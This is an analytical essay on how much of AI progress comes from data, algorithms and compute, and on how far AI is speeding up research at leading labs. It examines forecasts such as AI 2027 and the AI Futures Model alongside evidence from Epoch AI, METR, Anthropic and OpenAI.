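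For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

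The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44x, but the 2025 recipe and data combined were only about 15 times as efficient as those of 2019. That is a gain of 1.57x a year, about half the rate in the 2024 paper. Patel and Han attribute the difference partly to the small scale of their models and their choice of benchmarks. They also left out synthetic data and post-training.

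Their runs were also tens of millions of times smaller than the largest known run, Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. Larger models can absorb almost anything. Many improvements to model design were valuable because they kept very large training runs stable, a benefit that experiments on small models would mostly miss. Data's share could therefore be smaller at the frontier.

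Attributing more progress to data and less to algorithms does not by itself weaken AI 2027's half-and-half rule, because the forecasters count data as software. It may strengthen the case that AI can speed up the software half. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could test many data improvements simply by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

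Synthetic data causes a more serious accounting problem, because producing it may take a large model. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has the same problem. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so gains that came from the teacher's compute look like improvements in software.

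### Algorithms that need large training runs

The 2024 estimate implied that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small modern Transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM network, together gave a 7.9x gain at this scale, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

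To find the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. Ho cites these experiments for the Transformer's steeper line. In the paper's revised figures, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extended both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as compute-efficient.

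The other scale-dependent change was in how labs divided compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to put most of any extra compute into model size. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. Following the later advice gave little benefit in small runs but a 3.7x gain at the 2023 scale. All other changes together contributed 2.6x.

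Multiplied together, the three factors give about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a log scale. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times larger, but over eleven years that is only 2.5x a year instead of 2.1x.

Gains that depend on scale are hard to divide between algorithms and compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year, so software growth of 2.1x a year would give algorithms 34% of the total gains. Crediting compute with every scale-dependent gain would reduce the algorithms' share to about 4%. That would be unreasonable, since a lab that had used the same compute on LSTMs would not have got those gains. But a lab that had the Transformer and no money for larger runs would have missed most of them too.

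The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers of the same size, it stays about twice as high. The design never changes, so all the apparent progress comes from the growth in compute.

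*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple model of the extreme case, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Capability rises in proportion to A while A is smaller than T, but can't go above T². If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, and raising it further has no effect until the lab gets more compute.

This evidence has limits. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the gain. But they didn't run experiments on data, and they left out post-training and everything after 2023. Ho finds better data a more convincing explanation for the most recent gains, because capabilities rose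 in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

If scale-dependence is as strong as these experiments suggest, AI 2027 expects too much software progress from OpenBrain in late 2027, when its training compute grows slowly. Past rates of algorithmic progress come from a period when compute was growing several-fold every year, so they may overstate what the same research effort would achieve with nearly constant compute. Whether key improvements carry over from small models to large ones is a crux of the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lab short of compute would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do.

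### Measuring down and measuring up

The size of an algorithmic gain also depends on the performance level at which researchers measure it. They can estimate how much less compute today's methods need to match an old model, or how much more compute the old methods would need to match a current one. The two answers would be equal if better methods cut compute needs by the same factor at every performance level. In the LSTM comparison, however, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at the easy target and 29x at the harder one.

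Kokotajlo and Lifland think that measuring down misses most of what matters, because old methods may be unable to reach some new capabilities with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best computer programs.

This is a large part of their disagreement with Tom Davidson, whose model of AI takeoff depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress on fixed hardware accelerates. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is about 4, while Davidson's latest estimate at the time of their forecast was 1.2. Davidson estimates r mainly by measuring down, then doubles the result to allow for new capabilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the correction should be much larger.

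Distillation supports part of their case. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to match an existing model, but it doesn't let a lab go beyond the best model it already has. A gain measured down may therefore help a follower copy the leader's model while doing very little for the leader, which needs gains measured up to stay ahead.

Those gains are harder to measure, because nobody uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model with ten-year-old methods for comparison. They may also depend more on compute, since the Transformer's advantage is larger at high performance, and only labs that can train large models benefit from that.

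Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI's capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute. In this model, neither can make up for a lack of the other. If AI could do more kinds of research but no more efficiently, the lab would have to spread its compute over more tasks. If AI became more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only humans could do would hold research back.

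He then estimates a separate return for each, comparable to r. The return is 3.45 for capability, which he calibrates with METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency. The intervals around both estimates include values below 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to be right that capability has grown faster than efficiency measurements suggest, though Tadepalli thinks the slower of the two determines the overall pace. The rate of efficiency progress is his largest source of uncertainty, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

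### GPT-5, a better model from a smaller run

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a useful test case because it improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. In a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Yafah Edelman and colleagues attribute the drop in compute to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting 2.65, a difference of 0.56, or about one year's progress at the usual rate. With k at 0.168, OpenAI would have needed exp(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute, to make the same gain with GPT-4.5's methods. Because GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, its software efficiency must have risen by more than 28x. If GPT-5 had used half as much compute, the efficiency gain would be 56x. The 28x figure is as sensitive to k as before, falling to 16x with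 a k of 0.20 and rising to more than 100x with a k of 0.12.

By this accounting, algorithms supplied more than 100% of the improvement, since compute fell. But starting from GPT-4.5 makes the gain look larger. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 already scored higher, at 2.28. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.51, so GPT-5 was only 0.14 better, a gain that would take about 2.3 times the compute.

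The improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 also depended on inference compute, which the formula for effective compute leaves out, so the whole gain is counted as software progress. Reasoning models use more inference compute for each answer because they work through a problem at length first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but they add that it made the models much more expensive to run.

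Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of that acceleration may have other causes, because Ho and colleagues find that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, before the first reasoning models.

Post-training also uses more compute as labs scale it up. According to an article summary in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs expected that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at its early-2025 pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. Edelman and colleagues predicted in their title that GPT-6 would probably use at least as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

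## How much does algorithmic research depend on compute?

A lab can raise its effective compute by using more compute for a larger training run, which increases C directly, or for testing ideas, which increases S if some of the ideas work. AI 2027 counts the resulting algorithms as software gains. But if researchers with fewer chips would have found them more slowly, part of the gain comes from hardware.

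Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply that research speed rises with about the 0.4 power of experiment compute, so ten times the compute would make research 2.5 times as fast. The exponent is a guess based on a poll of six people. Attempts to measure the dependence from labs' own records have produced conflicting results on whether researchers can make up for missing compute at all.

### Where research compute goes

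Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models took only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The $5 billion is based on press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which relied on projections for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brings the research cost to $2 billion, and added it to the training cost because it didn't know how OpenAI separated the two. If OpenAI spread the research cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall only to about 8%.

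The pattern also appears at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the spending.

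For 2024, AI 2027's compute forecast assigns the leading lab 100,000 H100-equivalents for training runs and 10,000 for experiments, a ratio of ten to one. Epoch AI's estimate is nine to one in the other direction. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Epoch AI groups experiments with synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. But if labs already use most of their research compute for experiments, OpenBrain could gain less in 2027 by moving chips from training to experiments than the forecast assumes.

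GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, because OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The gain in software efficiency between the two models therefore came with a large increase in research compute, which the formula for effective compute leaves out.

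### From chips to software in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model describes how compute leads to better algorithms. In the model, a lab divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Real labs' proportions have changed quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started at 1% or less.

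The model begins with coding labour. For each coding task i,

labour on i = human coders on i + η × compute running AI coders on i

The factor η is how much labour a unit of compute supplies. It is zero until AI can do the task at all, and it rises as effective compute grows. The model combines the tasks into total coding labour, L, so that having plenty of one kind of code does little to make up for a shortage of another. If AI did nine-tenths of the tasks at almost no cost and all the human coders moved to the remaining tenth, L would rise about 32-fold. Because people in large teams get in each other's way, the model takes the square root of L, which reduces the gain to 5.6x.

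Coding labour and experiment compute, K, then combine into experiment throughput, X, the rate at which the lab completes useful experiments:

X = [α × K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Here α is the weight on compute. The exponent 0.65 gives diminishing returns, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The negative value of ρ makes the two inputs mild complements, so each is more useful when the other is plentiful, and neither can fully replace the other. If K and L both equal 1 today and have equal weights, the 32-fold gain in coding labour raises throughput only 2.2-fold.

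Even unlimited coding labour would raise throughput only so far, because compute stays fixed. The ceiling is α^(1/ρ), which is about 87x if compute and labour have equal weights and 10x if compute has a weight of 0.7. The forecasters' 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times today's.

Research effort, R, is throughput multiplied by research taste, T:

R = T × X

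Taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. On a scale where the median researcher has a taste of 1, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI systems' taste rises with effective compute, and they replace any researcher with worse taste.

Effort finally raises software efficiency:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

Software efficiency S grows at the rate R ÷ S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each further percentage gain therefore takes more effort as S rises. If the lab permanently doubles its effort, growth doubles immediately but then falls back as S climbs, so the lasting effect is a higher level of software efficiency. With β at 1, software ends up twice as efficient as it would have been, and with β at 2, 1.4 times as efficient.

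Compute therefore has more roles in this model than the two in the basic argument. Labs use it to train AI models, run experiments and run AI coders. It also improves the coders' ability and the AI researchers' taste, because both depend on effective compute, which includes training compute.

### The poll behind the 0.4 exponent

The model requires an estimate of how much research slows when experiment compute shrinks. For AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland had two informal polls. One, on Twitter, drew 185 answers on how much faster research would go with ten times the compute. The other, a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, covered the same question and how much slower research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer for a tenth of the compute was 0.6 times the present speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 to 1.

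Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the respondents' work needed less compute than research at the leading labs. They lowered the figure to 0.4, which they describe as speculation.

The compute exponent a comes from assuming that research speed is proportional to K^a, where K is compute. If a tenth of the compute gives 0.4 of the speed, then 0.1^a = 0.4, so a = log 0.4 ÷ log 0.1, or 0.40. By the same calculation, the other answers give quite different exponents.

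| Answer | Change in compute | Research speed | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter poll, 185 people | 10x more | 1.2x to 2x | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| Slack poll, 6 people | 10x more | 1.18x | 0.07 |
| Slack poll, 6 people | 10x less | 0.6x | 0.22 |
| The forecasters' adjustment | 10x less | 0.4x | 0.40 |
| The forecasters' extrapolation | 30x less | 0.22x | 0.45 |

Respondents thought that losing compute would hurt more than gaining it would help. This is plausible if compute and researchers are complements, because a team with ten times the chips runs short of people to design experiments. The asymmetry also means that no single exponent describes both a lab that loses compute and one that gains it. An exponent of 0.4 would give a 2.5-fold speedup from ten times the compute, which is more than either poll found.

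AI 2027's later multipliers depend on this guess. To estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would help, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined replacing everyone at the lab with a copy that works 30 times as fast. Each copy has a thirtieth of the compute per hour it works, so research per working hour falls to 22%, and the total speedup is about 7x instead of 30x. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many copies and by 2.5 for making every copy as good as the best researcher. After a deduction for the copies' lack of diversity, they got 26, close to the scenario's 25.

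If the exponent a is constant, the 7x step equals 30^(1 − a). If Kokotajlo and Lifland had used the poll's unadjusted answer, with an exponent of 0.22, this step would have been about 14x and the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher about 52.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The effect of giving a lab far more labour, which a poll about losing chips cannot show, depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This measures how readily a lab can replace one input with another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and compute eventually limits progress.

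When σ is exactly 1, output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed power. This is called the Cobb–Douglas case, and METR (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's assumption for labour and compute as similar to it. The project's ρ of −0.155 corresponds to a σ of 0.87.

The table shows how much the results depend on σ. It assumes that both inputs have equal weight today and leaves out the AI Futures Model's separate allowances for diminishing returns.

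| Elasticity σ | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with 100x the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10x | 1x | 1x |
| 0.87 | 0.29x | 6.7x | 87x |
| 1 | 0.32x | 10x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 0.46x | 35x | no limit |

Raising σ from 0.87 to 2.58 changes the effect of a compute shortage by less than a factor of two, but changes the effect of having 100 times the labour by a factor of five.

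The highest and lowest values in the table come from one study. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a lab chooses its mix of researchers and compute to get research done as cheaply as possible. The amount of compute per researcher should then respond to relative prices:

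ln(K ÷ H) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

where H is the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. With 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, they estimated a σ of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. If compute and labour were complements, cheap compute should have left the labs spending relatively more on people.

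Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. They did this because the experiments needed to improve models may have to grow as the models do. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Labs kept shifting their spending towards these experiments anyway, which suggests that they could not do without them. This version gave a σ of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

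Whitfill and Wu see better data as the advantage of the first version. The second has the advantage that adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

The second version also has a data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because the second version controls for training compute, it also removes all the variation in research compute, and the estimate depends only on how each lab's headcount moved with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version "could be badly wrong" because the fixed ratio holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

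The assumed research compute is also far too low in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of the higher figure would cost roughly $30 million to $40 million at ordinary rental prices, whereas OpenAI reportedly recorded $1 billion of research compute in 2024. A constant error would not bias σ, but one that grew over time would.

The compute exponent can also be estimated from spending shares. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that if a lab allocates its budget efficiently, the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of the budget. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' salaries, which leaves at most about two-thirds for compute.

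With an exponent of two-thirds, a lab with a tenth of the compute would work at 22% of the speed, and AI 2027's multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher would fall from 26 to about 12. This exponent is probably too high, because the compute costs include the final training run. The rule also holds only for small changes in a lab that spends its money well. If the lab spends badly, its spending shares reflect only what its managers believe about the value of compute.

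### Innovations that need large runs

If the best ideas show their value only in large models, labour could not replace compute, however carefully researchers worked. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago raised this possibility and tested it by dividing past innovations into two groups. Compute-independent innovations help small models and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent innovations do little for small models, or even harm them, and help only large ones.

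Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, is an example of a compute-dependent innovation. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. It became valuable as models outgrew the memory of their chips. By contrast, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, sped up the training of small networks in 2016 and is still common in large models.

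The team then trained a model with 165 million parameters, about a ninth the size of GPT-2, and measured how much more compute it would have needed to predict text as well without each innovation. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a compute gain of about 3.5x. The team took its estimates for compute-dependent innovations, 10x to 50x or more, from published results.

Josephson suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. That overstates their share, because gains multiply. On a log scale, a 10x to 50x gain from compute-dependent innovations makes up 65% to 76% of the total when combined with a 3.5x gain from the others. The evidence also comes from very few inventions, since nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and some of its derivatives.

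The Transformer shows that researchers can discover an innovation without large runs even if its full benefit appears only in them. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it already had a 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM at a target easy enough for small models to reach. A researcher with few chips could have seen that it was better, though not how much its advantage would grow with scale. Josephson's team measured how much innovations help at one scale, but did not establish how much compute it took to discover them.

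Josephson reports a related objection from Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer of the world's training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that the leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a month at 30% of their rated speed perform about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/250 of GPT-4's training compute, but six times that of a typical notable model in 2023. Experiments of that size might reveal most compute-dependent effects, and only a lab with plenty of chips could run many of them.

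DeepSeek-V3 offers mixed evidence on how much algorithmic research depends on compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on H100s. DeepSeek's methods evidently saved a lot of training compute. But Josephson points out that the most important of those methods work best at scale, and the 2.8 million hours exclude any compute DeepSeek used to find them.

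### Progress from experiment compute alone

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the importance of compute to its limit by leaving researchers out. In the notation used here, their equation is

dS/dt ∝ S^(1 − β) × K^λ

A compute-only model of software progress has the same form as the last step of the AI Futures Model, but experiment compute replaces research effort, so neither labour nor taste matters. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. When training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as compute itself, because compute contributes both directly and through software efficiency. The model also implies that AI-driven progress on a fixed stock of chips, the central event of AI 2027, cannot last.

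Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software efficiency has grown about 3.5x a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, as training compute has since 2020, λ/β is ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5, or 0.78. A lab with ten times the compute for both purposes would eventually have software six times as efficient as it otherwise would, and so 60 times the effective compute. This exponent is not comparable with the 0.4 from the poll, because 0.78 applies to the level that software efficiency eventually reaches and 0.4 applies to the speed of research in the meantime.

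Whitfill and colleagues use the model to forecast AI's time horizon, which METR defines as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI would reach month-long tasks in 2033, whereas extending the trend gives 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years instead of four.

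Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains language models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. This supports the link from training compute to capability, but it does not test the claim that experiment compute alone produces better algorithms. They also acknowledge that other models would predict the same result.

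Historical data may not show how much algorithmic research depends on compute. If staff and compute grow at similar rates, an equation that includes human researchers makes the same prediction as one that leaves them out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the leading labs' staff have grown two- to threefold a year while the stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold. When both inputs grow this fast together, almost any division of credit for algorithmic progress between them fits the data.

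### Getting more from each experiment

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that hardware limits research. They expect sharply diminishing returns from faster coding unless AI also becomes better at choosing experiments. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the top humans. They argue that returns do not visibly diminish at the top of the human range and that nothing suggests humans are near the limit.

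The surveyed employees implied that the best researchers' choice of experiments is 3.25 times as valuable as the median researcher's. If so, choosing experiments that well speeds up research as much as having 19 times the experiment compute, assuming research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.4. With an exponent of two-thirds, the equivalent is about six times the compute. The thousandfold figure has no comparable support, since the absence of visible limits is weak evidence about abilities that nobody has observed.

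The AI Futures Model incorporates the same view by multiplying throughput by taste, so a shortage of chips never reduces the proportional benefit of better taste. If taste rises as effective compute to the power m and compute is fixed, software efficiency S grows at a rate proportional to S^(m − β). When m is greater than β, growth accelerates without new chips. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, and it has a 38% chance under Lifland's parameters. Halving experiment throughput would halve the growth rate at any given level of software efficiency, but it wouldn't stop the acceleration.

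Taste probably cannot always multiply throughput in this way. If better taste only meant fewer failed experiments, a lab where one in ten experiments succeeds could gain at most a factor of ten. Larger gains would require AI to think of much better ideas to test. Researchers develop taste partly by seeing how experiments turn out, and those lessons go out of date as models change. A lab that runs few experiments might therefore also improve its taste more slowly.

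Evidence on AI systems' research taste is limited and mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly relative to human ones, and a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra that found weaknesses in both taste and execution. High ratings for ideas do not show that AI can choose which of many possible experiments should get a lab's compute.

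AI might also save compute by making small experiments more informative. In Whitfill and Wu's example, a lab with equal amounts of research and training compute can run one experiment at frontier scale. If its researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of that size, it can run 1,000 experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume this ability stays constant, but an AI that extrapolated better would let the lab run a larger number of useful experiments with the same compute, even if σ were close to zero.

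A lab with abundant AI labour could also move into research that needs less compute. The AI Futures Project leaves this out of its model, and Lifland gives it as one reason he expects faster progress than the model predicts. Tadepalli's model simplifies further by using compute only to run AI researchers, so his estimates of the returns to capability and efficiency do not show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

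The most direct test would vary research labour and compute separately. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes that labs randomise how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, and adds that using AI labour instead of people would make this cheaper. Labs could also ask research managers, at even lower cost, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If doubling both added little to the gain from doubling compute alone, that would suggest that a shortage of compute, not researchers, was holding the teams back.

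## How much has AI sped up research at the leading labs so far?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If algorithms supply half of normal progress, as AI 2027 assumes, this implies that AI has sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.6, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 4. AI 2027 projected a factor of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027.

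The multiplier limits how much a leader can gain over its rivals from automation. A follower that gets no help from AI has a multiplier of 1, so a leader with a multiplier of 2.6 and the same staff and chips would improve its algorithms 2.6 times as fast. Real followers also use AI, so the leader's advantage is smaller.

Labs also publish much larger numbers, such as the share of code that AI writes, the share of research it leads and how much faster employees think they work, but none of these is a progress multiplier.

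### Code, research tasks and bottlenecks

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic's model Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code by mid-2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it is based on the number of lines of code and doesn't account for their quality.

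Even a true eightfold gain in coding would speed up research by much less. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the gain when only part of a process gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that the part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the researcher would work 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the researcher would work only twice as fast. Anthropic has already run into this limit. The Next Web reports that its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it.

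In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to measure research instead of code. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, gives these figures and describes the 26% as work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in how Claude judges research could affect the result.

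The index also can't be converted into a speedup. If people used to do that 26% of the work and now spend the time on everything else, then by Amdahl's law research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the research that people lead, or smaller, if Claude is leading projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked, but by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices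 customers pay.

A day of agent time isn't the same as a day of a researcher's work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, which doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI found that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

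OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, and it doesn't estimate the overall speedup. Its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began keeping track in January 2025, but they also had much more compute, so the increase doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

### How long a task can AI finish?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam looked at the length of research task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time, called their 80% time horizon. By his reading of OpenAI's data, it had stayed near 15 minutes on the company's real research tasks, even as scores on standard tests rose.

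In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November follow-up with new data from OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew from June to October, but far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real research is messier.

This is good evidence that AI cannot yet do most research alone, but weaker evidence about the progress multiplier. Anthropic employees told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assistance, with little fully autonomous research, and an assistant can save a lot of time on 15-minute tasks. The success rate may also understate how much the agents have improved, because OpenAI reports that its researchers have been giving them longer and higher-level work.

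The other main measure of speedup on individual tasks is employees' own estimates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites gains of 1.4x to 2x from a METR survey of technical workers and about 4x from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. By October, Anthropic employees in informal Slack polls estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

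METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that an Anthropic staff survey gave little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. The Slack polls do show that employees believe their speedup is growing.

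### Anthropic's 2x test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" across its research as a whole. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

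The threshold applies to overall progress, including the part that comes from more compute. Under the half-and-half rule, a lab needs a progress multiplier of 3 to double its overall speed. A lab whose algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast because of AI would still be below the threshold.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration of research due to AI. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, says the company's August risk report had reached the same conclusion. Neither document shows that the speedup was small, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the Opus 5.5 card put it at 1.5x or more.

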